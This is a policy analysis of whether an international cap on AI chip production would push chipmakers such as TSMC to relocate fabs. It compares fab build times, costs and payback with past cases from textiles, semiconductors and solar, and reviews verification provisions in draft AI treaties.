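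Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Experience shortens the work. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which relies on Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that construction of the first American projects took up to three years and that TSMC has cut the usual time for an overseas fab from about six quarters to four or five. The figures in quarters probably cover only the building, since they are well below Wei's estimate for a whole fab.

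The next step is to install the machines and get them running. TSMC was moving machines into its second Arizona fab in mid-October 2026 and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so this step takes most of a year. At Desh, three Daewoo engineers had the sewing machines running in about four months.

Daewoo also trained 130 beginners for Desh in at most eight months. A fab needs people who are harder to find. Hartware reports that TSMC plans to hire more staff in the United States, mainly specialists in the electrical and mechanical systems of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Some of the expertise stays in Taiwan, where TSMC introduces each new process because the factory has to work closely with the research teams.

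Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The 3nm process went into production in Taiwan in late 2022 and should reach Arizona in 2027. A foreign fab nearly five years behind would still have a place in the AI market, because Wei names AI and other high-performance computing as the main reason for adding 3nm capacity. The delay may also shrink. In October 2025, Wei said that TSMC was preparing to bring its 2nm process to Arizona sooner (TrendForce, 2025).

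A chip designer must then approve the process. It makes test chips, adapts its design and plans capacity with the manufacturer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei says that all this takes about five years for a customer that switches to a rival. A customer that accepts chips from another TSMC site already has a working design, so approval should take much less time. That difference favours existing manufacturers over any new firm that a host country might set up.

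In the last step, the fab raises its yield, the share of chips that work. Arizona's first fab quickly became profitable, but its earnings were unsteady. A second article by TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC's American subsidiary earned NT$4.2 billion (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025, its second profitable quarter in a row, but only NT$41 million in the third quarter. Chen says the fab was contributing to profits again by July 2026. Even in Taiwan, a new process takes years to earn a normal return. TSMC expected its 3nm process to reach the company's average gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, only in the second half of 2026, almost four years after production began.

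### The foreign fabs compared

The table combines TSMC's statements with press reports up to October 2026. TSMC's most recent dates come from *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a summary of the company's October investor call by the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網.

| Plant | Main products | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4nm logic | Operating | Late 2024 |
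| Arizona, second fab | 3nm logic | Built, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | Advanced logic | Under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Older types of chip, including image sensors | Operating | Late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3nm logic | Under construction | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Chips for cars and industry | Under construction | Depends on demand |
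| Tainan, Taiwan, fab in the April 2026 plan | 3nm logic | Under way | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, fab announced in October 2026 | 3nm logic | Planned | First half of 2028 |

The schedule for Arizona's third fab is uncertain. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC would start installing machines there later that year, but Chen later reported a date of September 2027. The 2028 estimate for the fab's first contribution comes from *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), an investment magazine's account of the October call.

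The Dresden plant and Kumamoto's first fab are poor examples of AI chip production abroad because they make older types of chip, which a cap on AI chips would presumably not cover. Kumamoto's second fab and the Arizona site are better examples.

TSMC can add a fab much faster at home. It announced its latest Tainan fab in mid-October 2026 and expects production in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That is 15 to 20 months, compared with more than four years for the first Arizona fab. The gap overstates how much slower it is to build abroad, since companies may announce projects at different stages and Tainan already has a cluster of TSMC fabs. Arizona is becoming such a cluster too, and its second fab is ahead of its original 2028 date. A country that has never had an advanced fab is best compared with Arizona in 2020.

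### Whether the investment pays

TSMC's chips cost more to make abroad. The company forecasts that its new overseas fabs will lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and by 3 to 4 points later. Hartware expects fabs outside Taiwan to have about 20% of TSMC's capacity by 2028. If they also account for a fifth of sales and lower the company's margin by 3 to 4 points, the margin on those sales must be 15 to 20 points below the Taiwanese level. TSMC's overall gross margin is about two-thirds, so an overseas wafer would cost roughly one and a half times as much to make as a Taiwanese one.

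Nepalese garments cost at most 25% more than Indian ones, yet Nepal seems to have needed the quotas on India to win orders. By contrast, TSMC's margins are high enough that wafers made overseas can be profitable even without a production cap.

Company-wide figures allow a rough test of the relocation condition for a fab, with these assumptions:

- **Plant cost.** The fab costs $22 billion, the average for the first three in Arizona.
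- **Sales.** At full output it sells $10 billion of chips a year. TSMC made $101 billion of capital investments in the three years to 2025, and its forecast for 2026 implies about $54 billion of extra revenue. The same ratio would give a $22 billion fab nearly $12 billion a year, but part of TSMC's growth came from higher prices and busier old fabs.
- **Income.** The fab keeps 45% of its sales, before the cost of the plant. TSMC's operations generated cash worth about 62% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the extra cost of producing abroad takes away about 17 points.
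- **Timing.** The fab sells nothing for three years, reaches half its output in the fourth year and full output in the fifth.
- **Discount rate.** It is 10% a year, as in the garment example.

The table shows what all the fab's income is worth, in billions of dollars, when the company commits its money. The investment pays where the figure is above 22. The higher-price columns assume that a cap raises chip prices by 30% while costs stay the same, so yearly income rises from $4.5 billion to $7.5 billion. For comparison, a Hong Kong clothing licence cost an average of 42% of the garment's export price.

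| Last year of sales | Today's price | Price 30% higher | Today's price, two-year delay | Price 30% higher, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 14.9 | 24.9 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| Year 15 | 21.5 | 35.8 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| Year 20 | 25.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Year 30 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 24.1 | 40.2 |

At today's price, the fab has to keep selling until year 16 to recover its cost, or until year 24 if construction runs two years late. At a price 30% higher, it recovers its cost by year 10, or by year 13 with the delay. The hypothetical garment plant recovered its cost in six months, so a clothing firm could profit from a quota that was likely to last only a year or two. Even at the higher price, a chipmaker would need to count on about seven years of sales after a three-year wait, which would be easier under a cap meant to last for decades.

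These dates are sensitive to the assumptions. The test counts the full plant cost on the first day, although a real company pays in stages, so it understates the fab's returns and overstates the damage from delay. It also assumes steady sales for decades, which overstates returns because older processes lose value and machines need replacing. Today's price also reflects a severe shortage. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but is unsure whether it will dip before then.

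The fab might not receive the full 30% increase either. Under the textile quotas, American importers kept part of the rent, and Nvidia and other chip designers could do the same under a cap on chips. Wei says TSMC avoids sudden price increases because it wants its customers to succeed. Memory makers have been less restrained. In July he put one memory company's gross margin at 86% and said he was jealous. If chip designers kept most of the gain from a cap, they could still use some of it to help pay for a fab abroad.

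A fab would also be more likely to stay open after the restriction ended than the relocated factory in the garment example, which had to close. A fab that has 45% of its revenue left before counting the cost of the plant can survive a large fall in price. Its owner might regret the investment but would have good reason to keep producing.

### EUV machines, memory and packaging

Even with enough money and time, a new fab may not be able to get the EUV machines it needs to print its finest patterns, because ASML is the only supplier. During TSMC's July call, an analyst noted that ASML had just announced plans to expand its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether TSMC's competitors might take more of the machines. TSMC's finance chief had said earlier in the call that the company foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. A newcomer without that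 relationship would probably wait longer.

A cap could free some EUV machines. If a state's allocation forced its fabs to cut production, their owners could install the idle machines in another country, unless they were refused export licences. A cap that only stopped growth would leave the existing machines in use, so a new fab abroad would need new ones.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 58% of the market by revenue, while Samsung, also of South Korea, and Micron of the United States had 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030. A state that attracted a logic fab would still have to buy memory from these firms before it could supply complete AI chips.

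Memory production is not moving out of Korea quickly. SK Hynix's board approved about 54.3 trillion won ($38 billion) of investment through 2031, nearly two-thirds for fabs in South Korea, as Channel NewsAsia's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* reports. Memory makers also depend partly on logic fabs, because TSMC makes the base chip for some memory stacks on its 3nm process.

Advanced packaging is scarce too. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method from Intel, since customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC. Specialist packaging companies also take some of the work. The machines that test finished chips were in short supply as well. TSMC expected to spend 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion on packaging, testing, mask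 making and related work.

The most demanding packages are hard to copy. 周 reports that TSMC mass-produces packages 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, with a yield above 98%. TSMC plans a 2028 version 14 times that area that holds up to 20 stacks of memory. A new packaging plant might make simpler products but lose the customers who want the most powerful chips.

### Why relocation would be slow and easy to see

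Very few companies could move advanced chip production, and they publicise their plans. Before a fab makes its first chip, the owner has to buy land, apply for permits, order machines years ahead and explain the spending to investors. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it had nearly 25 projects under construction. Over the next several years, it plans 13 advanced-process and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six more overseas (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Officials looking for new garment suppliers had to search monthly import figures for products whose sales had already risen, whereas a press release might be enough to identify a large commercial fab.

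The long wait also gives governments time to act. The United States limited garment imports from Bangladesh only after at least five years of exports. A state that noticed a new fab when construction began would have two to three years to negotiate before the fab sold anything.

The chance of such a response makes the investment less attractive. Suppose a chipmaker sees an even chance that governments will close the new site to AI chips before it opens, leaving the plant worthless. The expected income is then half the figure in the table. At today's price, the fab would not cover its cost even with sales until year 30. With the higher price and no delay, expected income by year 20 would be $21.3 billion, just short of the $22 billion cost. A credible promise to extend the cap could therefore deter a chipmaker from building a fab even if it did not convince everyone. Garment firms could tolerate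 this risk because they recovered their money quickly.

The skills would spread more slowly as well. Most of Desh's trainees left for other garment firms, but TSMC protects its methods more closely. It has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk's companies plan in Texas, but Wei insists that TSMC operate any factory involved. A former TSMC engineer can't open a rival fab with a bank loan and a few dozen machines, so one relocated fab would add to output without leading to hundreds more.

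These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but visibility did not stop quota hopping in textiles. American officials could see Bangladesh's exports rising and still took years to set limits. Investing in a fab is also less risky if the host state refuses to join the agreement, since other governments might then have no legal way to close it.

### Why it could still happen

TSMC is already spreading its production for reasons other than a cap. Hartware expects the United States to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2nm and newer processes by 2030. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would probably pay for four or more additional plants, including packaging. He credited the support of American customers and of the federal, state and city governments. A cap would strengthen this shift, much as quotas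 sped up the growth of a garment industry that low wages might have brought to Bangladesh anyway.

#### Subsidies

Subsidies lower the cost of a plant to its owner. The US government is to give SK Hynix up to $500 million in loans and $458 million in grants for a plant in Indiana that will cost more than $4 billion, so the grants cover at most 11% of the cost. If a government paid 11% of the cost of the $22 billion fab, the fab would recover the rest by year 14 at today's price instead of year 16. A state that wanted its own AI chips for military or industrial reasons might pay much more, and could accept a fab that never made a commercial profit.

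#### Room at existing sites

TSMC already has land, suppliers and trained staff in Arizona, which saves time when it expands there. It has also sent a team to assess sites in Texas. Wei told investors that the timing of the Arizona expansion would depend on the market, and TSMC brought forward its second fab there after American customers asked for faster production. If a cap raised the price of chips, TSMC could speed up projects it had already planned.

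Esquel, a shirtmaker with factories in several countries, could shift orders among them. TSMC could do the same only if it had spare capacity abroad, because a fab running at full capacity cannot take on another site's orders, while a garment factory can often add a shift or more machines. If TSMC expects a cap, it therefore has a reason to build that capacity before the cap takes effect.

#### Conversion of older fabs

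A company can sometimes make more AI chips without building a new fab. TSMC is converting 5nm machines in Taiwan to make 3nm chips. It plans to close two old fabs that process small wafers and use the space to support its advanced production. It has also decided to use the 3nm process in its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan. A cap that counted only new buildings would not cover these changes.

Not every old fab is suitable for conversion. Converting a fab from 5nm to 3nm is fairly easy because both processes use EUV machines, but a plant that makes image sensors would need many new machines and probably extensive rebuilding. Conversion is therefore most useful to countries that already have recent fabs and does little for those with only old ones.

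#### Moving only the packaging

SK Hynix's plant in Indiana shows how a chipmaker can move part of its production abroad while keeping wafer fabrication at home. The company's Korean fabs will make memory wafers and ship them to Indiana for packaging and testing, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*. The company broke ground in August 2026 and expects the cleanroom to open in the second half of 2028 and volume production to start in the third quarter of 2029. The plant's eventual capacity is hundreds of thousands of wafers a year.

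Packaging is cheaper to move than wafer production but takes about as long. The Indiana plant needs three years from ground-breaking to volume output and costs less than a fifth as much as a $22 billion fab. The comparison is loose, because this plant will package memory, which another plant must join to logic. But if an agreement counted each AI chip against the country that packaged it, a manufacturer could leave its fabs in place and build only a packaging plant in a country with a spare allocation. Hong Kong used Chinese sweater panels in the same way until the United States changed its origin rule.

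#### Where the new production would go

Chipmakers can move production quickly mostly to countries that already have advanced fabs or packaging. The United States is an obvious party to any cap, and Japan and Germany would probably join too. If those states shared a global total, TSMC could use spare allocation in Arizona without taking world output above the limit. If the agreement limited only Taiwan, production in Arizona would add to world output, as garments from Bangladesh did under the MFA.

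A manufacturer could produce chips without a cap in a state outside the agreement, but it would have none of the advantages of an established site. It would have to train staff, find suppliers and secure scarce machines, and could expect delays at least as long as those at its first Arizona fab. Based on the figures above, it would still have a reason to try if the cap raised prices substantially and seemed likely to last.

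## What happened when chip and solar trade rules depended on place of production

Chipmakers have never faced a cap on output, but they have faced trade measures that depended on where their chips were made. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan held back its exports of memory chips. Some production then moved to avoid the agreement's price floors, and South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, gained market share. The European Community in 1989 and China in 2025 treated a chip as originating in the country where it was fabricated, so packaging it elsewhere did not change its origin.

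### Hong Kong radios with Japanese transistors

The first such dispute was over transistors, the single-switch devices that came before chips. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm, 1993) recounts that American producers asked for import quotas in 1959, after Japanese transistor sales to the United States rose from 1,000 to 1.8 million in a year. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to calm the dispute in 1960 by setting quotas and minimum prices for Japanese transistor radios sold in the United States.

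Manufacturers in Hong Kong bought Japanese transistors and used them to build radios, which they sold in America for $6 less than equivalent Japanese models. In May 1962 MITI suspended transistor exports to Hong Kong, and a few months later it limited their quantity. Britain, which governed Hong Kong, threatened to keep Japanese cotton cloth out of the colony in return.

MITI had no authority over Hong Kong's radio factories, but it could cut off a part they needed. Countries that set garment quotas could not do the same, since a factory in Bangladesh or Nepal could buy cloth and sewing machines from many countries.

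### Japan's production cuts

By the spring of 1982 Japanese companies had about 70% of the American market for the newest dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, which hold a computer's working data. The market collapsed in 1984–85, and American firms accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price. Flamm reports that in May 1985 American negotiators asked Japan's trade ministry, MITI, to persuade Japanese companies to invest less in new capacity, but MITI refused.

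In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement that settled the dispute. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department would calculate a minimum American price for each Japanese company based on that company's costs. Japan would also watch export prices in other countries and help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. Both governments disclaimed policies that "stimulate inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity", according to the text reproduced in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), but companies remained free to build as many fabs as they wanted.

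A minimum price is hard to maintain while factories are producing more than buyers want at that price. According to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996), MITI therefore tried to reduce the supply of the chips. It issued demand forecasts to guide production, and in February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in output. It had no legal power to enforce the cut, but it could delay export licences for firms that ignored it.

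Europe complained to GATT, and the panel's report, *Japan* (1988), describes the system. In January 1987 MITI began requiring a licence for chip shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months. Exporters also had to report their prices, and could face up to six months in prison for failing to report or reporting falsely.

Japan told the panel that companies could ignore the forecasts and that any restraint was their own commercial decision. But in April 1987 it had written to Washington that it had used "administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs". Japan was then facing American tariffs for failing to carry out the agreement, so it had reason to exaggerate its control, while before the panel in Geneva it had reason to understate it.

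The panel gave more weight to the companies' behaviour. Between September 1986 and January 1987, before MITI tightened its measures, some firms kept producing and exporting as before. The panel concluded that government pressure had made them change course, and that the forecasts had helped to reduce production. This is good evidence that guidance held output down in 1987, but the panel did not estimate by how much.

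American pressure also helped. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Irwin reports that the tariffs persuaded companies to follow MITI more closely, and by November the US government was satisfied that the dumping had stopped. It had taken more than a year of monitoring and a trade sanction to get a few large companies in one country to comply.

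### How much of the shortage was due to the agreement

The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory prices normally fall quickly once a chip is on the market. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales and secondarily to the production cuts. He adds that by 1988 the cuts had begun to affect investment in new capacity.

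Other accounts explain the price surge differently. In the Los Angeles Times (1988), some analysts attributed it more to the industry's usual cycle than to the agreement. Tech Monitor noted that companies had built their one-megabit chip lines in 1985–86, when overcapacity was hurting them, and suspected that customers were inflating demand by placing the same order with several suppliers. Flamm's later book *Mismanaged Trade* puts more weight on policy. According to *Flawed Policy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, he traces large regional price differences to reduced investment in Japanese capacity, which MITI arranged at first and the industry later continued by itself.

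The agreement also set minimum prices for another type of memory chip, the erasable programmable read-only memory (EPROM), but Irwin finds no similar price surge. American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, and Japan's share was much lower than in DRAMs. All but two of the American firms that sold DRAMs to other companies had stopped making them by the end of 1985. The comparison is imperfect because demand for the two products may have differed, but it suggests that the restraint mattered most where few producers outside Japan could fill the gap. Production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than DRAM production was, so a limit on the main producing country could raise their price sharply.

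The restraint also continued after the policy ended. SUNS (1989) reported that Japan told GATT in March 1989 that it would abolish the forecast committee and check export prices only after shipment. American DRAM prices still stayed well above the official minimum. Irwin and Flamm both think Japanese companies may have learned to coordinate without MITI during the period of controls.

The companies under restraint profited greatly from the higher prices. Market analysts cited by Irwin put Japanese profits on one-megabit DRAMs at $1.2 billion in 1988. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor guaranteed memory makers above-normal profits, and that Japanese firms accounted for about 90% of those makers' production. These extra profits were the chip industry's version of quota rent, and the restrained producers collected much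 of it, as Hong Kong's licence holders had.

### Malaysian assembly and American fabs

The quickest response was to move assembly. In August 1986, within weeks of negotiators reaching a deal, Motorola agreed to buy unpackaged memory chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States. Irwin describes this as a way to avoid the price floors. The difficult work stayed in Japan, just as sweater panels were still knitted in China when they were joined in Hong Kong.

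Traders could avoid the higher US chip prices without building a factory. Chips were cheaper in Asia, and there were stories of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and driving them over the US border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so if each chip was $2 cheaper, one trip could save a buyer more than $40,000.

Japanese companies also opened fabrication lines in the United States to escape the price floors. Unlike the Malaysian arrangement, this moved the most expensive stage of production. The agreement probably sped up the move, but trade friction had already started it. Flamm records that in 1981 NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, fearing dumping complaints, announced plans to make DRAMs in American plants. In July 1985, a year before the agreement, NEC said it would export less to the United States and produce more there.

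High prices also gave chip buyers a reason to leave the United States. When the first price floors nearly doubled the American price of a 256-kilobit DRAM, the American Electronics Association warned that its members might have to build computers abroad. A production cap would make chips scarce everywhere rather than more expensive in one market, so it would not create this particular incentive.

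### South Korea's entry

The Japanese controls did not apply to three South Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* called South Korea a key beneficiary of the agreement, because higher memory prices made it easier for its companies to earn money. Samsung's share of the memory market rose from 1.4% in 1986 to 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993.

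South Korea began its push into mass-produced memory in 1983, and Samsung was already selling chips before the agreement took effect, so the agreement did not start the industry. Irwin says it "accelerated" the Korean firms' entry, which fits the dates. Unlike Daewoo, which took its knowledge of garment making to Bangladesh, the Korean chipmakers were rival companies building at home, so their growth is better described as diversion than as quota hopping.

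American companies with no DRAM production did not take the same opportunity. In June 1989 six of them, including Intel and Hewlett-Packard, each put $50,000 into a planned joint producer called U.S. Memories, which IBM also supported. The project collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and large buyers such as Apple would not commit to future purchases. Two years of high memory prices were not enough to finance a new producer. The firms that gained already had working lines or had started building before the shortage. They were the Koreans, Texas Instruments and Micron, a small American company whose sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

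South Korea eventually faced trade measures too. In April 1992, less than six years after the agreement with Japan, Micron accused Korean companies of dumping. American officials had taken about as long to limit garments from Bangladesh. The Korean government offered an agreement modelled on Japan's, but Micron opposed it and the Commerce Department did not pursue it. The duties that followed were small, from 0.74% for Samsung to 7.19% for Hyundai, and by then Samsung was close to becoming the world's largest producer of some types of DRAM.

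The agreement, however, set a minimum price rather than a cap on output. A Japanese company could make as many chips as it liked if it could sell them at that price, and the minimum did not apply to sales in Japan. Under a binding cap, the company could not legally make chips beyond the cap at home at any price, so the pressure to build abroad could be stronger.

### Europe's diffusion rule

In February 1989 the European Community decided that assembling a chip in Europe would no longer be enough to make it European. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 288/89* (1989) set a chip's origin as the country where diffusion took place. Diffusion is the step in which a fab adds small amounts of other elements to chosen parts of the silicon to form the circuits. The change mattered to manufacturers because European businesses had to pay duty on chips made outside the Community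 (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

Tech Monitor listed what several foreign companies were then doing in Europe. Under the new rule, their plants fell into two groups.

| Company | Work in the European Community, early 1989 | Could its output there count as European? |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | Fabrication in Scotland | Yes |
| Motorola | Fabrication in Scotland | Yes |
| Intel and Harris | Some fabrication through joint ventures in France | Yes, for those chips |
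| Fujitsu | Assembly in Ireland | No, if fabricated elsewhere |
| Toshiba and Hitachi | Assembly in West Germany | No, if fabricated elsewhere |

Fujitsu, Toshiba and Hitachi had put the production stage that was easiest to move in Europe, but under the rule that stage no longer gave their chips European origin. Tech Monitor reported that Japanese companies were now expected to have no choice but to build fabs there. This forecast was made as the rule came in, so it cannot show that the rule caused any fab built later.

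Companies had other reasons to build in Europe. American firms had long invested there to avoid the chip tariff, and the Community was preparing a single market for 1992. According to Irwin, the Community also agreed with Japan in 1989 on minimum prices for Japanese chips. Each of these policies gave Japanese companies a reason to build fabs in Europe, so even a wave of new fabs after 1989 would not show how much effect the origin rule had.

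European law already gave assembly little weight in deciding origin. In a 1989 judgment published by BAILII, the European Court of Justice held that simple assembly was not a substantial enough process to determine origin. The judgment also set conditions under which officials could presume that a company had moved assembly out of the country that made the parts in order to evade trade measures. Officials relying on that presumption had to judge a company's motives, whereas under the diffusion rule they only had to establish where the fab was.

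The 1989 rule may no longer apply. The Trade Hub's *Electronic integrated circuits*, a commercial guide to customs rules, lists assembly as one way a chip can now acquire its origin for ordinary EU duties.

### Solar cells

Solar panel production is harder to move than garment production but easier to move than advanced chip production. One factory makes the cells, which turn light into electricity, and another wires them into panels, which is the easier step to move. The duties the United States imposed on Chinese solar cells in 2012 applied even when the panels were assembled in another country. Manufacturers then expanded both cell production and panel assembly in Southeast Asia. In 2023 the US Commerce Department found that some of this production circumvented the duties because the factories were processing Chinese materials. Low costs and growing demand for panels also favoured the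 region, so the duties cannot explain the whole move. But the sequence resembles what happened in the sweater trade, where a rule that did not count the last stage of production gave firms a reason to move an earlier one.

### China's 2025 guidance

In April 2025 China was imposing retaliatory tariffs on American goods, and chip importers did not know which chips counted as American. Many were designed in the United States, fabricated in Taiwan and packaged elsewhere. On 11 April the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members to declare the wafer fab's location as the origin, whether or not the chip was packaged.

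SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) reports that the association based this on an existing customs principle, under which a product originates where its four-digit tariff code changes. Fabricating a chip from a blank silicon wafer changes the code, but packaging the chip does not.

Whether American chipmakers had to pay China's tariff, then 125%, depended on who owned the fab and where it stood. Baptista and Pan (2025) report in *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs* that American companies that had their chips made by foreign manufacturers did not have to pay. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* names Texas Instruments and Intel as examples of companies that made chips in the United States and were exposed to the tariff.

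According to Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China’s Semiconductor Market*, some observers had wondered whether a company could avoid the tariff by sending chips through a third country or doing part of the assembly there. Under the guidance, neither would change the origin of a chip fabricated in Texas. To avoid the tariff, Texas Instruments would have to fabricate the chip outside the United States, while a company that already used a Taiwanese manufacturer would not have to move production.

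The rule therefore penalised fabrication in the United States at a time when Washington was trying to attract it. Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the rule was also expected to help Chinese chip manufacturers. Neither effect is evidence that anyone built a fab because of the guidance. A fab takes years to build and governments can change a tariff within weeks, so in the short term companies are more likely to move orders between existing fabs.

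A tariff is also weaker than a cap in that an importer that badly needs an American chip can pay the 125% tariff and buy it. Under a cap, no payment would make a chip lawful once the fab's country had used up its allocation.

### Counting chips by fab instead of packaging plant

Under the earlier hypothetical cap, fabs in state A have used up their five million units and state B has a million to spare. If each chip counts against the state where it is packaged, A's fabs can make another million chips and send them to B for packaging.

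If the allocation follows wafer fabrication, those chips count against A and the chipmaker gains nothing by shipping them. To use B's spare million, it has to fabricate in B. Motorola's assembly of Toshiba chips in Malaysia would have failed under this rule. The Japanese fabrication lines in the United States and Samsung's fabs in South Korea would have passed, because their chips were fabricated in another country.

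A fab rule is also harder to check at the border. A customs officer can't tell from a finished package which of a company's fabs made the chip inside, so the declaration has to be compared with the fab's production records. Only a few companies make the most advanced logic chips, so this is a much smaller task than tracing sweater panels through thousands of workshops. But if a chip's logic and memory come from different countries, it has two places of wafer fabrication. An allocation would then have to specify which wafer determines the chip's origin, or count each part against the country that made it.

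## What draft AI agreements say about new fabs, and which rules would stop relocation

Counting AI chips by the fab that made them would not stop a chipmaker from building a new fab in a state with spare allocation or one outside the agreement. Existing proposals include strict controls on the machines a new fab needs. But most enforcement research deals with secret production, whereas garment factories moved openly.

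### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The institute's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would have inspectors follow logic chips and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chips reach a declared data centre. A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring. A factory whose output the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips until tracking became possible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

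The draft would allow, but not require, the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, to limit yearly chip production. Any limit should leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but prevent a country from stockpiling enough chips to develop superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. The draft gives no figure for the limit.

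The draft treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips.

| What a party wants to transfer | To another party | To a state outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, and tracked | Presumed denied |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |

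Scher and colleagues explain that a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. They worry that a state might join, build a chip industry with other members' machines and then withdraw. The council would therefore assess the risk of withdrawal or diversion before approving a transfer. Because its decisions must be unanimous, China could block new machines for TSMC's fabs in Arizona, and the United States could block machines for a fab in China.

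Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no seat on the initial council. The draft suggests Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

### Whether any draft allocates output by state

The institute's draft does not divide the yearly total among states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) comes closer, proposing that governments or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan assign production quotas to their domestic manufacturers, as part of an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Its models are OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and American production quotas for controlled drugs. The plan is harder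 to apply to companies with fabs in several countries, because a plant like TSMC's in Arizona could count as American or Taiwanese.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found production caps and export controls on fab equipment only in these two. Six of the eight would track chip production. Three include fab inspections, but neither of the two with caps does. The institute's draft would probably have to add inspections when it filled in its annex, because a cap has little effect unless someone can count the chips.

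### Watching, inspecting and closing fabs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready such measures are. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work before governments could use it, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
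| Shut down a fab in a way other states can verify | High |
| Restrict chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspect fabs, for example to enforce a maximum number of chips | Medium |
| Check that new chips contain built-in control mechanisms | Low |

These are preliminary estimates, but the order is plausible. Satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab is running, but enforcing a cap also requires knowing how many AI chips the fab made. Barnett and colleagues also describe a complete pause in the production of new AI chips. A pause would be easier to verify than a cap, and chipmakers could not relocate to use another state's allocation because no state would have one. But it would also forgo any benefits the new chips might have brought.

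Inspectors could identify every relevant fab by tracking EUV machines, as Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Once inside, they could take samples of chips partway through production, as Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The samples are meant for checking that chips contain the required control mechanisms, but the same access would also help inspectors count chips.

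Counting chips at the fab is easier than looking for them later. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, although this figure rests on a single analysis. A centre a tenth of that size may look like an ordinary commercial building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

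Secret fabs are a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. The argument weakens if developers learn to build dangerous AI with less computing power, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. They think even this fab would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

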